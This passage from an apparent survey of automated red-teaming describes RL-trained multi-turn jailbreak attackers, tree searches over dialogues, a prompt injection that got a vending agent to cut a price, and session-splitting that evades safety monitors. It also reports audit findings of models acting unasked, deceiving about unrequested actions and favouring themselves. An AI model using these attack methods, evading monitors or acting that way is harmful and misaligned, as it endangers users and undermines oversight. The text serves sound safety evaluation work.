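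An earlier method, *TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025; also circulated as *RL-MTJail*), instead adds rewards for signs of progress. The base reward is the harmfulness of the final reply, and each turn adds two more. One equals the harmfulness of that turn's reply, or zero if the target refused. The other measures how similar the reply is in meaning to the goal, and counts for more in later turns.

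With Gemma-2-9B as the target, the final-reply reward alone gave an average ASR@3 of 65.4%. Adding the first per-turn reward raised this to 75.5%, adding only the second raised it to 70.4%, and adding both raised it to 77.8%. The gain was largest on Gemma. On the other three targets, the two extra rewards together added only about 2 points on average. The similarity reward also discourages a conversation that stays on another subject until the last message, which is how S-A-C-P-C begins.

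A third approach is to count only what comes after a message. Suppose that a conversation earns 0.8 on turn one and 0.1 on turn two. If both messages get credit for the total, the second benefits from a reward it did nothing to earn. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, avoid this by giving each turn its own advantage:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = I_{i,t} + \alpha F_{i,t}$$

$I_{i,t}$ compares the reward at turn $t$ with the rewards at the same turn in the rest of the group. $F_{i,t}$ does the same for the sum of all later rewards, and $\alpha$ sets how much those later rewards count. A second version sets the weights from the spread of rewards in the group. The two versions performed almost equally well, averaging 97.9% and 98.3% over four targets. SEMA scored 86.6% and TROJail 86.2% on the same measure. MJ's attacker was also a newer and slightly larger model than TROJail's, so its lead over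 TROJail doesn't come only from better credit assignment.

Those scores allow three attempts and count a harmful reply on any of five turns as a success. With one attempt allowed and only the last reply counted, the second version of MJ scored 71.4% on Llama-3.1-8B, its practice target, and SEMA scored 71.1%. On four other models, MJ's lead was larger, at 57.2% to 43.9%.

MJ's reward probably explains much of the difference between the two measures. It adds up the harm in every reply, so an attacker gains most by getting a harmful answer as early as possible and has little reason to make sure the last reply is harmful too. In successful attacks, MJ's first harmful reply came on turn 1.67 on average, compared with turn 3.06 for SEMA. An average below two means many of these "multi-turn" attacks worked on the first message. A high score for such an attacker is therefore weak evidence about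 failures that take several turns to set up.

### Learning when to stop

In most closed-loop attacks, a judge ends the conversation once the attack has succeeded. SEMA-Auto does this itself. From the second turn on, it outputs a "continue" or "terminate" marker, followed by the next message if it continues.

When Feng and colleagues trained such an attacker with ordinary GRPO, its decision whether to continue or stop collapsed within one or two updates. The attacker either always used every turn or always stopped after its first message, and it never recovered. Two runs with the same settings but different random seeds ended at opposite extremes. Rewarding shorter conversations or correct decisions mostly failed to prevent the collapse.

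They give three reasons. The starting model was already poor at deciding when to stop, often stopping after a refusal and continuing after the target had complied. Once the model no longer chose one of the two options, no rollout contained that option, so no reward could bring it back. Finally, whether to stop depends only on the latest reply, but the advantage depends on how the other rollouts scored. An attacker that correctly stops after a success can still receive a negative advantage if the rest of its group scored higher.

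To fix this, the researchers took the decision whether to stop out of the reward. The attacker first learns from practice conversations that contain the correct decisions. During GRPO, it then receives a separate training signal based on comparing each decision with the correct one, which is to stop if the latest reply scored at least 0.9. As the researchers gave this signal more weight, the accuracy of the decisions rose from 0.597 to 0.921, where 0.5 is chance.

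Changing the 0.9 threshold also changes what kind of attack the model learns. At 0.7, the attacker averaged 1.02 turns, so it had in effect become a single-turn attack. At 0.95, it averaged 2.47. The final practice rewards in all five runs were between 0.919 and 0.937, so a tester who watched only the reward would not notice that the attacker trained at 0.7 had in effect stopped testing multi-turn conversations.

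Feng and colleagues trained three attackers separately against each heavily defended model. The table gives the attackers' success rates on HarmBench with one attempt.

| Attacker | Reads replies | GPT-oss-120B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-6-Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | No | 61.6% | 40.9% | 54.1% | 26.4% |
| TRACE | Yes | 54.1% | 39.0% | 27.7% | 3.8% |
| SEMA-Auto | Yes | 80.5% | 53.5% | 66.0% | 38.4% |

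TRACE reads replies and assigns credit turn by turn, yet it scored below SEMA on every model, so access to replies doesn't guarantee a better search. TRACE barely learned to attack GPT-6-Astra, and a tester who used only TRACE would have reported that model as almost immune.

### Training against many defenders

All these attackers trained against fixed targets. OpenAI's GPT-Red (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) instead trained through self-play, in which the attacker and its targets learn at the same time. The attacker began as GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model.

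GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user or developer. In each round, the program picks a task, a defender and a place where the attacker may insert text. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender through a tool and revises it based on the result. When the attacker submits a final version, the program checks that the attack is valid, inserts it and lets the defender continue its task. The attacker earns a reward for causing the failure, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task. Training then uses these rewards to update both models' weights.

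The practice environments include web browsing, email and calendars, calls to software functions, coding tasks and images. Others involve jailbreaks, some over several turns. But most of the attacks are a single insertion, so from the defender's side the repeated trials resemble PAIR's refinement of one prompt more than a conversation. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks, and its strongest results come from prompt injection. In one test, it posed as an administrator and got an AI agent running a real vending machine to cut an item's price to $0.50.

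When trained against only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. In another experiment, the researchers trained an early version against nine defenders with fixed weights, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Many did not transfer. The attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses, which is useful for coverage but also means that a model's resistance to attacks found on another model is weak evidence of safety.

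GPT-Red's rewards also counted some attacks as successful when the defender had arguably done nothing wrong. In one exercise, the defender was told to avoid symbols and pictograms, and an automatic check enforced this. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the check counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases. For jailbreaks, the researchers reject attacks that don't look like plausible user conversations. This keeps the results realistic but steers the attacker away from strange inputs that might also work.

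### What the practice target and turn limit exclude

Even with the same reward, the choice of which model the attacker trains against can change a test's conclusion. Xiong and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter attacker separately against four models and tested each version on all four. The table gives ASR@3 on HarmBench.

| Practice target | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
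|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5% | 85.5% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.3% | 92.0% | 75.5% | 93.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.3% | 92.0% | 83.8% | 95.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.3% | 86.3% | 48.0% | 93.8% |

The attacker trained against Mistral broke Llama on 45.3% of goals, while the one trained against Llama itself broke it on 84.5%. Mistral is easy to attack, so crude attacks probably earned full reward and training did not push the attacker towards subtler ones. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training against tougher targets produces more general attackers.

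He and colleagues found that training on a more resistant model does not always produce a stronger attacker. GPT-oss-20B resists most untrained attacks better than Llama does, but an attacker trained on it succeeded on only 56.0% of HarmBench goals against Llama, compared with 79.7% for one trained on Llama. Training on both models gave 84.5% against Llama and 83.6% against GPT-oss-20B. Variety in the training targets may therefore matter as much as difficulty. Training on Llama alone can also leave an attacker nearly ineffective against other models. Park and colleagues' Llama-trained attacker scored at most 3.6% on GPT-oss-20B when only the last reply of a single attempt counted.

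Varied targets don't guarantee varied attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker converged on a small set of framings, a problem known as diversity collapse. Other designs generate the practice conversations differently. DialTree, for example, trains on conversations from a dialogue tree.

A low turn limit in training rules out slow attacks, while a high one may require more good messages than the attacker can write. *SEMA* tested limits of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 turns with a 3-billion-parameter attacker. Success was highest at seven and fell at ten, perhaps because such a small model can't reliably plan ten good messages in advance. A closed-loop attacker can continue past its training limit. TROJail was trained on conversations of at most five turns but kept improving when Xiong and colleagues allowed more, levelling off at seven or eight. But it was never rewarded for an attack that succeeds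 only on turn nine, so it could find one only by extending what it had learned in shorter conversations.

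## How does tree search over a dialogue work, and what does pruning discard?

A tree search continues the same conversation in several ways and, after each turn, selects which versions to pursue. Most prompted attackers instead follow one conversation at a time, and most trained ones learn from separate conversations.

Each node in the tree is a partial conversation, and each branch adds one turn, so the tree's depth is the number of turns. The branching factor is how many messages the attacker tries from each node. The width is how many nodes the program keeps after each turn.

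When a turn produces more nodes than the width allows, the program chooses which to keep using an estimate of each node's true value, often just the judge's score for the latest reply.

### Branching over prompts

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, which adds branching and pruning to PAIR. In each round, an attacker model writes several variations of the current prompts, and an evaluator model drops those it considers unlikely to work. The program sends the rest to the target, each in a fresh conversation, and the evaluator scores the replies. If no prompt succeeds, the highest-scoring ones go into the next round.

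Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of goals with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for the best earlier method. On GPT-4 Turbo, allowing only one variation per round cut TAP's success rate from 84% to 48%. A version that branched but didn't prune came within 12% of the full method's success rate and needed nearly twice as many queries. Branching therefore accounts for most of TAP's extra jailbreaks, and pruning mainly saves queries.

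A program can also favour some branches without cutting the others. *TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) arranges 164 single-message strategies in a tree and adjusts the probability of each choice after every attempt. A strategy that has done badly becomes unlikely but remains possible, and the adjusted probabilities carry over from one goal to the next. With only ten attempts per goal, however, an unlikely strategy may never be tried.

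### Following partial answers

Zhou and Arel (2025), in *Tempest*, branch over whole conversations. A judge scores each reply from 0, for a safe answer or refusal, to 10, for a fully harmful one. The program ranks conversations by their running total,

$$\Gamma_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} g(r_i),$$

where $g(r_i)$ is the score of the reply at turn $i$. After each turn, it keeps the conversations with the highest totals. It also collects partial answers and useful tactics from every branch and gives them to the attacker on all the others, which is the role of the shared notes in the attack loop.

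A running total favours conversations in which the chatbot leaks a little at every turn. In the detective-novel case, suppose one conversation scores 2, 2 and 2 for vague talk about the suspects. Another scores 0, 0 and 5, because on turn three the chatbot nearly names the gardener. If the program can keep only one, it keeps the first, because its total is 6 and the other's is 5.

Zhou and Arel tested Tempest on 100 JailbreakBench goals with at most five turns per conversation. Against GPT-4, it succeeded on 97% of goals, using about 48 queries per goal. Crescendo succeeded on 70.9% and GOAT on 87.9%, each with ten attempts and 60 queries per goal. When Tempest kept one branch open instead of five, its success rate fell from 97% to 41%.

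As with ActorAttack's extra actors, extra attempts could explain much of that difference. Ten separate single-branch runs would take about as much compute as the tree. If each run had a 41% chance on every goal, at least one would succeed on over 99% of goals, though the true figure would be lower because goals differ in difficulty. Measuring how much the tree itself adds would require repeated runs of the single-branch version.

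The paper's pseudocode and main text describe the pruning rule differently. In the pseudocode, a conversation with a total of zero can survive if there is room for it. In the main text, the program discards conversations that stay at zero or show minimal compliance. If applied from the first turn, the main text's rule would drop any conversation with a truly harmless opening, including the bookshop sequence S-A-C-P-C. The program can't drop every conversation at its first refusal, because in one published example GPT-4 refuses, later complies in part and finally answers in full. Zhou and Arel didn't compare this rule with any other, so their results don't show how many failures it misses.

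### Searching over kinds of message

In *MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the program chooses a kind of message before the attacker model writes it. Expansion introduces people, things or ideas related to the goal. With the detective novel, it might ask about the family's gardens. Decomposition splits the goal into questions that each look harmless, for example who had a key and who was out at nine. Redirection asks from a particular role or situation, for example on behalf of an audiobook narrator who needs to choose a voice for the culprit.

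Their attack, MUSE-A, explores sequences of these moves with Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs. The program follows the tree from the root to its edge and then plays out the rest of the conversation with sampled moves, adding the first new turn to the tree as a node. It then records along the whole path whether the attack succeeded, and starts again from the root. At each conversation $c$ already in the tree, it picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

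$$\frac{Q(c,a)}{N(c,a)}+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(c)}{N(c,a)}}.$$

$Q(c,a)$ is the number of successes that followed the move, $N(c,a)$ is the number of times the program has tried it, and $N(c)$ is the number of times the program has visited the conversation. The first term estimates the move's value as its success rate so far. The second term is larger for moves with few tries, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In this made-up case, the program has visited a conversation ten times and $\lambda$ is 1.

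| Move | Tries | Successes | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| Decomposition | 3 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Redirection | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.52 | 1.52 |

The program tries redirection again next, although it failed the first time. A poor first result lowers a move's priority but doesn't remove it from the search. If the budget runs out before the program returns to that move, however, the effect is the same as pruning it.

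MUSE-A has an unusual test for success. After every turn, it asks the target the original harmful question, with the conversation so far as context, and judges only the reply to that question. An opening can therefore get credit for making the target more likely to answer, even if the replies to the opening itself are harmless. But the test misses harmful replies given earlier in the conversation. If the chatbot names the culprit to help the audiobook narrator and then refuses the direct question, MUSE-A records no success.

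Averaged over five targets, MUSE-A succeeded on 37.8% of HarmBench goals and ActorAttack on 20.9%. He et al. used different targets, attacker models and judges, and found the opposite order. ActorAttack averaged 36.6% and MUSE-A 21.7% over three models and three test sets. So a tree search like MUSE-A's doesn't reliably beat an attack like ActorAttack, which plans its questions along a few separate lines.

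Yan and colleagues also removed each kind of move in turn. On Llama-3-8B, this lowered the HarmBench success rate from 35.8% to between 29.1% and 30.7%. On JailbreakBench, the rate fell from 22.2% to 14.6% without decomposition, and to about 18% when either of the other two was removed. Any two kinds of move thus achieved most of the success rate of all three, though the averages don't show whether they succeeded on the same goals. Every version kept the tree search, so this experiment doesn't measure its contribution.

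### A tree used only in training

DialTree (Guo et al., ICLR 2026) uses a tree to train an attacker. The attacker, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first trains on 397 example conversations. It then trains on 500 goals against a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

At each node, the attacker samples four actions, each consisting of private reasoning followed by a message. The attacker's state includes the goal and its reasoning from earlier turns, neither of which the target sees. A conversation ends when a classifier detects a harmful reply or after five turns.

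Three rules prune the tree. The first drops any branch where the attacker omitted its reasoning or message, and the second drops messages that have strayed from the goal. The third keeps at most 32 nodes per turn, chosen at random. If no conversation ended early and the first two rules removed nothing, the search would take up to 340 queries per goal. Under the same conditions, a given four-turn conversation would have a one-in-eight chance of surviving the random cuts after turns three and four.

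The topic rule is more permissive than it sounds, because the program drops a message only if a classifier puts the chance that it contradicts the goal above 10%. The classifier decides whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A question about similar books neither implies nor contradicts a request for a novel's ending, so a classifier that worked as intended would let S-A-C-P-C through.

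The order of the checks also affects what pruning discards. In Guo and colleagues' pseudocode, the topic check comes before the target sees the message, so an off-topic message that would have worked is never sent. In their main text, the check comes after the target replies and applies only if the attack hasn't yet succeeded.

GRPO training then compares the all-or-nothing rewards of the surviving conversations from one tree. Shared openings make this comparison more informative. If two conversations are identical up to turn four and only one succeeds, the credit and blame for the shared turns roughly cancel, so the update mainly reflects the turns where they differ.

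DialTree uses tree search only to train its attacker. In testing, the attacker holds a single conversation of up to five turns, and it succeeded on an average of 81.5% of HarmBench goals across 12 targets. On Claude 4 Sonnet it succeeded on 71%, up from 1.5% before the tree-based training stage. This is surprising because Xiong and colleagues found that attackers trained on an easy target did poorly against harder ones. Pruning can affect these scores only through what the attacker learned in training.

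Guo and colleagues tested which parts mattered using a smaller setup with 200 training goals and two actions per node. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DialTree | 71.5 | 86.5 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| Without the format rule | 62.5 | 75.5 | 58.5 | 65.5 |
| Without the topic rule | 61.5 | 83.0 | 63.5 | 69.3 |
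| Without either rule | 47.0 | 69.5 | 37.0 | 51.2 |
| Separate conversations, no tree | 59.0 | 81.0 | 59.0 | 66.3 |

The tree added 9.8 points on average, and the two rules together added 25. The version with a tree did better on nine of ten targets and tied on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The exact gains are uncertain because results varied between training runs of DialTree, with standard deviations of 3 to 11 points on five commercial models.

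Much of the benefit of pruning came from removing unusable output. As training went on, the attacker tended to stop following the required format, and without a countermeasure over 70% of its outputs became invalid. Guo and colleagues reduced the problem by not penalising the format markers in unsuccessful conversations. Dropping the remaining malformed branches loses little, because they can't continue. The topic rule improved the attacker by about 7 points on these targets, but that gain doesn't measure how many promising conversations the rule removed. Guo and colleagues did not test the effect of the random cut.

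Success rose as the tree's depth increased from one to five turns and fell slightly at seven. Guo and colleagues suggest that a single reward at the end gives too little guidance in longer conversations. Success also rose as the number of actions per node increased from one to two and then four. Guo and colleagues measured the variety of the practice conversations with Self-BLEU, which is higher when texts share more wording. Self-BLEU fell from 0.554 with one action to 0.221 with two and 0.160 with four, then rose to 0.269 with eight, when the attacker began to produce near-duplicates.

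Guo and colleagues also report that DialTree discovered new strategies, meaning ones absent from the 397 training examples. In its conversations, they found false pretexts, gradual escalation, switching between languages, and requests that collect an answer piece by piece. Most of these strategies were already in the literature. Crescendo used gradual escalation and Jigsaw Puzzles split up requests, both in 2024, and one of the attacks Yan and colleagues use for comparison is a multilingual jailbreak from the same year.

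Rediscovering these tactics is still useful evidence that training can take an attacker beyond its examples. But the underlying Llama model's original training data may have included them, in which case the practice conversations only made the model use them more often.

### Guiding the search with a learned value

In *Value Probes*, Jao and Lampinen (2026) compared several ways of choosing which branches to keep, with the rest of the search unchanged. They looked for 18 unwanted behaviours, including blackmail, disregard for animal welfare and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed the messages, and the targets were three sizes of Google's open model Gemma 3. The search kept four conversations at a time, tried two continuations of each and ran for 12 turns, producing 96 replies.

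To train a value estimate, they first calculated values for conversations from earlier audits, working backwards from the end:

$$V(s)=r(s)+0.9\cdot\frac{1}{|C(s)|}\sum_{s'\in C(s)}V(s').$$

Here $r(s)$ is a judge's score between 0 and 1 for node $s$, and $C(s)$ is the set of nodes that continue $s$ by one turn. At the end of a conversation, the value is the judge's score. A second version replaces the average over $C(s)$ with the highest value. Suppose the bookshop assistant reveals the ending on turn five and each earlier node has only one continuation. The node after turn one then has a value of $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$, although the judge scored it zero.

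During a search, later turns don't exist yet, so the program has to predict the value. A value probe does this with a weighted sum of the target's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe uses activations from one layer, averaged over the words of the latest turn. Jao and Lampinen fitted the weights to the calculated values, with a separate probe for each behaviour.

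The probes were compared with random selection and with a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, which forecast how strongly the target would show the behaviour in the coming turns. The judge rated each candidate three times, which added 288 calls per audit. The probes need almost no extra computation because the target produces the activations anyway.

The baseline was Petri, an auditing tool in which the auditor model decides when to continue a conversation and when to roll it back. Petri had the same token budget as the tree search. The table shows the highest score a separate judge gave to any node, averaged over the 18 behaviours.

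| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tree, random selection | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Tree, probe trained on average values | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Tree, probe trained on highest values | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Tree, Opus 4.8 as judge | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Most of the improvement over Petri came from the tree. Tree search with random selection improved on Petri by 0.15 on the two larger models and by more on the smallest, and selecting with probes added 0.06 to 0.10. The probes did about as well as the judge, which uses much more compute and wasn't clearly better than random selection on the 27-billion-parameter model.

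The bookshop example is different because it has only one failing path, so random pruning left only a 1 in 64 chance of finding the failure. If a behaviour can appear to some degree on many paths, a wider search is likely to find it even without guidance. Taking the highest score also favours any method that produces more nodes for the judge to rate, which could have inflated the tree's lead over Petri. It doesn't affect the comparison between random selection and the probes, because their trees are the same size.

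A developer may have few failures of a new model to train a probe on. Jao and Lampinen therefore ran conversations from audits of the smallest Gemma 3 through the larger models and trained probes on the resulting activations. On the two larger Gemma 3 models, these probes did as well as probes trained on the models' own audits. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, they scored 0.79, versus 0.68 for random selection. But a probe trained this way learns from the weaker model's failures, so it could give low values to conversations that lead to a kind of failure only the new model has.

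Probes can also learn the wrong features. In earlier experiments, Jao and Lampinen trained probes to tell conversations with a behaviour from matched ones without it. Some of these probes correctly ranked a random conversation of each kind 94% of the time on data constructed like their training data, but only about half the time on data constructed differently. They had apparently learned features such as writing style and length. A search guided by such a probe would discard branches for reasons unrelated to safety. Value probes also need access to the target's internals, so outside testers can't use them on most commercial models.

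### Lost to pruning, or never proposed

A program that keeps whichever conversations score highest after one or two turns may favour openings that tend to fail later and drop some that would have worked. When He and colleagues labelled the attacker's messages in five-turn conversations as safe, controversial or unsafe, they found that successful attacks typically opened with safe messages and became more harmful later. Many failed attacks were too aggressive at the start.

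Pruning branches after a refusal misses more failures in some target models than in others. He et al. found that attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover after a refusal in the first two turns, while attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did. Pruning refused branches would therefore miss real failures in Qwen2.5-7B but few in gpt-oss-20b.

Pruning can also discard a path to a failure by chance, because each node contains only one of the replies the target might have given. Suppose the target answers each message on such a path 60% of the time, and the program drops any branch where the target refuses. The path then survives four turns only 13% of the time. Sending each message twice and keeping the branch if either attempt gets an answer raises this to 50%, but doubles the number of messages sent per turn.

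A strict topic rule might discard many attacks that would have succeeded. TRACE penalizes messages in failed conversations for straying from the topic if their similarity to the goal falls below the 25th percentile for successful attacks at the same turn. By definition, a quarter of the successful messages at each turn also fall below that threshold. TRACE doesn't use it for pruning, but a tree search that did would lose at least a quarter of the successful five-turn conversations, and about three quarters if similarity varied independently from turn to turn.

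These rules can only act on messages that the attacker has written. If a failure needs a kind of message that the attacker writes 5% of the time, four independent samples include one with probability $1-0.95^4$, or about 19%. Eight samples raise this to 34%, though DialTree's near-duplicates at eight actions suggest that the real gain is smaller. Changing the attacker model, giving it new instructions or adding a kind of move may help more than widening the tree.

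In published experiments, the attacker's proposals matter about as much as the tree. When Guo and colleagues replaced DialTree's 8-billion-parameter attacker with a 3-billion-parameter one, average success on three targets fell from 78.5% to 64.5%. That 14-point drop is larger than the 9.8 points the tree added. However, the two sets of targets differ slightly, and a smaller model may also learn less from training. *MUSE*'s experiments with fewer kinds of move also changed the proposals, while *Value Probes* used the same proposing model throughout and changed only which branches were kept.

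A tester who knows of a failure the search missed can find out why by logging every proposed message, including those on dropped branches. If the log contains the next message of the failing conversation but the program then dropped that branch, pruning caused the miss. If the search reached that point in the conversation but the log doesn't contain the message, the attacker didn't propose it.

When no failure is known, the tester can continue a random sample of dropped branches to the end. If none of 20 such branches leads to a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of all dropped branches would have led to one under the same attacker and turn limit. A search that drops hundreds of branches per goal could still have missed dozens of failures.

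## What can a search for one harmful answer in one conversation not find?

Testers can continue dropped branches to see what pruning missed, but each branch is still one conversation aimed at a goal written in advance. Nearly all the attackers described so far have these two limits, so they can't find harm spread over several conversations or a kind of failure that nobody thought to list.

### Harm assembled from separate sessions

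Suppose the publisher's chatbot may discuss the characters in the detective novel but must not reveal the culprit. In one chat, a reader asks who had a key to the garden gate, and the chatbot lists the gardener, the lawyer and the cook. In another chat, with no memory of the first, it says that the gardener and the nephew were out at nine. The murderer must have had a key and been out at nine, so the reader can tell from the two answers together that it was the gardener, though neither answer alone identifies the culprit.

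Li and colleagues call this session-splitting. In their notation, the goal $T$ divides into parts $T_1,\dots,T_S$, one for each of $S$ sessions. The function $\Omega$, which selects the text to judge, combines what the sessions produced:

$$O=\Omega(H_1,\dots,H_S), \qquad s=\mathcal{J}(O,T).$$

A single history can't represent this, because the second chat starts from the initial context $C_0$, as every attempt in PAIR does. Its reply comes from $\mathcal{V}(\cdot\mid q_2, C_0)$. If the reader asked both questions in the same chat, the second reply would come from $\mathcal{V}(\cdot\mid q_2, H_1)$, and the chatbot might refuse because the two lists together identify the culprit. A tester who searched only single conversations could correctly report that no conversation reveals the name, even though any reader could work it out from two chats. The judge would also miss the failure, because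 it never receives the two lists together.

Li and colleagues also consider what a safety monitor in a deployed system would have to read to detect an attack. They distinguish three levels of observation, shown here with the detective case.

| Level | What the monitor reads | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | The current message and reply | A direct request for the culprit's name |
| Session | The whole of one conversation | Questions that gradually close in on the culprit |
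| Linked sessions | Several sessions or branches together | Two lists with only one name in common |

According to one analysis, a monitor that tracks a whole conversation can usually detect an attack that escalates within it, but detecting an attack split across several conversations requires linking them. The monitor can update its risk estimate after each turn, before the conversation ends. However, a provider can link only the conversations it knows are related.

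Li and colleagues tested only attacks that escalate a conversation or revise its strategy, because they found no session-splitting program suited to controlled tests of its parts. They therefore have no success rate for session-splitting to compare with those for FITD or X-Teaming, and they did not measure how well linking sessions would detect it. In August 2026, however, security researchers at Cisco Talos reported that malicious users of AI coding tools had evaded safeguards by splitting risky work across sessions and files.

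The judge does most of the extra work in testing for this kind of harm. The deterministic bookshop has 1,024 possible five-message conversations. Separate sessions don't affect one another, so a tester who has run all 1,024 needs no further queries to study combinations. But the judge would have to read 523,776 pairs and about 178 million sets of three. If the attacker also uses answers from one session to write messages in the next, the number of queries grows as well.

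Success is also harder to define. Both of the chatbot's lists followed its instructions, so it isn't obvious that the chatbot failed. The publisher could forbid all discussion of keys, but the chatbot would then refuse readers who only wanted to talk about the plot. The tester also has to check that the program that combines the lists couldn't have identified the gardener without them, for example from the book's cover.

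### Starting from a concern

A search for a goal named in advance can also miss other failures. Suppose an attacker is trying to get the culprit's name, and along the way the chatbot falsely tells a reader that a sold-out novel has gone out of print, in order to sell a different one. The judge gives that reply the lowest score because it doesn't name the culprit.

Petri, the auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 and that served as the baseline for value probes, searches more broadly. The researcher writes a seed instruction that describes a situation or behaviour to investigate in ordinary language. An auditor model turns this into a plan and carries it out on the target. It can write the target's system prompt, play the user, invent software tools and their results, roll the conversation back, and write the opening words of the target's reply. A judge then scores the transcript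 for many kinds of misconduct, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking.

For the bookshop assistant, the seed might be to test whether it puts sales ahead of honesty. The auditor could write a system prompt that sets a weekly sales quota, add a tool for checking stock, and play a customer who wants a novel that the tool lists as sold out. It could then raise the quota, make the customer more hurried, or make the stock report less clear. Petri's auditor controls nearly everything the target model reads, not just the user's messages.

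*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool to Petri that starts from a description of one behaviour. A model works out how the behaviour might appear and writes scenarios that could bring it out. Bloom runs these scenarios with a simulated user or simulated tools, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main measure is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Bloom leaves out Petri's rollbacks and prewritten openings so that it can measure how often a behaviour occurs when the conversation is steered less closely. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how widespread it is.

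### What the audits found

When Anthropic launched Petri, it ran the tool on 14 models with 111 seeds. Several models tried to report apparent wrongdoing by a fictional employer without being asked to. Anthropic had already seen this in earlier tests of Claude 4, but Petri made it easy to change one part of the scenario at a time. The models reported much less often when the system prompt gave them less freedom to act, and somewhat less often when the organisation's leaders were not involved. Some tried to report "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. An attacker that looks for harmful answers could not have found any of this, since nobody in these scenarios asks for one.

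Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 seeds. Two auditor models each ran every seed once, giving 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored each transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 deceived users unusually often, typically by taking an action nobody had requested and then misrepresenting it when questioned. A test that stopped at the first harmful reply could miss the misrepresentation.

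Anthropic also runs an automated behavioural audit on its new models. It reported that Claude Opus 5 had the best results of any Anthropic model up to that point, and that the later Mythos 5.1 regressed slightly in overall misaligned behaviour.

Bloom's results are narrower but easier to check. Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give models ten unusual traits, such as excessive flattery, and compared each with the same model without the prompt. Bloom distinguished the prompted model from the unprompted one for nine of the ten traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the unprompted model showed just as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a behaviour once someone has described it, which is easier than finding one that nobody has described.

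One of the Bloom experiments also shows that more turns can hide a failure. A model asked to choose between options that included its own work was more likely to favour itself in a single-turn test than in a longer conversation, where the extra turns gave it a chance to take back its biased first answer.

### How seeds, auditors and judges narrow the search

An open-ended audit still depends on someone's list of concerns. Anthropic acknowledged that 111 seeds were too few to explore many unusual cases. It later suggested trying draft seeds on a few models, sometimes including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet that misbehave more readily, to see whether a scenario can bring out the behaviour at all. But a tester who kept only the seeds that worked on older models would discard any scenario in which only a newer model fails. Song and colleagues' selection rule similarly favoured scripts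 that worked on many models.

A wider search cannot test each part as often. Jao and Lampinen note that the cost of extra branches, turns and judge calls already limits how much of a conversation tree an audit can explore, and every new combination of system prompt and tools starts another tree. With ten system prompts and ten sets of tools, the bookshop's 1,024 conversations become 102,400. *Petri 2.0* ran each seed twice per target. If a failure occurs in 5% of a seed's runs, two runs have about a 10% chance of showing it. A Bloom test of 100 conversations would almost certainly show a behaviour that occurs in 5% of conversations, but it covers only that one behaviour.

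An audit that uses a single auditor model may miss a behaviour that another auditor would have brought out from the same scenario. One trait that Gupta and colleagues gave a model was becoming more cheerful as a conversation went on. When GPT-5 conducted the conversations, the scores for the models with and without the trait differed by only about one point out of ten. With the other three auditors, the gap was about six points. The auditor's reasoning effort also changed how four Claude models ranked for favouring themselves, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed the least biased.

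Scoring many kinds of misconduct also creates more chances for error. Suppose a judge scores 12 kinds and wrongly flags each in 1% of harmless transcripts. If the errors are independent, about 11% of harmless transcripts get at least one false flag, or roughly 41 out of 362. Someone has to read the flagged transcripts to separate false flags from real failures. Gupta and colleagues checked judges against 40 transcripts labelled by hand, and the best judge's scores agreed fairly closely with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86. However, the researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by looking at that judge's mistakes.

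Even a perfect judge would need a definition of misconduct. Anthropic considers unprompted whistleblowing generally inappropriate for current models, which often have limited or misleading information, but accepts that it could in principle prevent serious harm. The average scores also depend on the seeds. If a tester adds ten scenarios that invite deception, a model's deception score can rise even though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic therefore treats the scores as meaningful mainly for comparing models on the same set of seeds.

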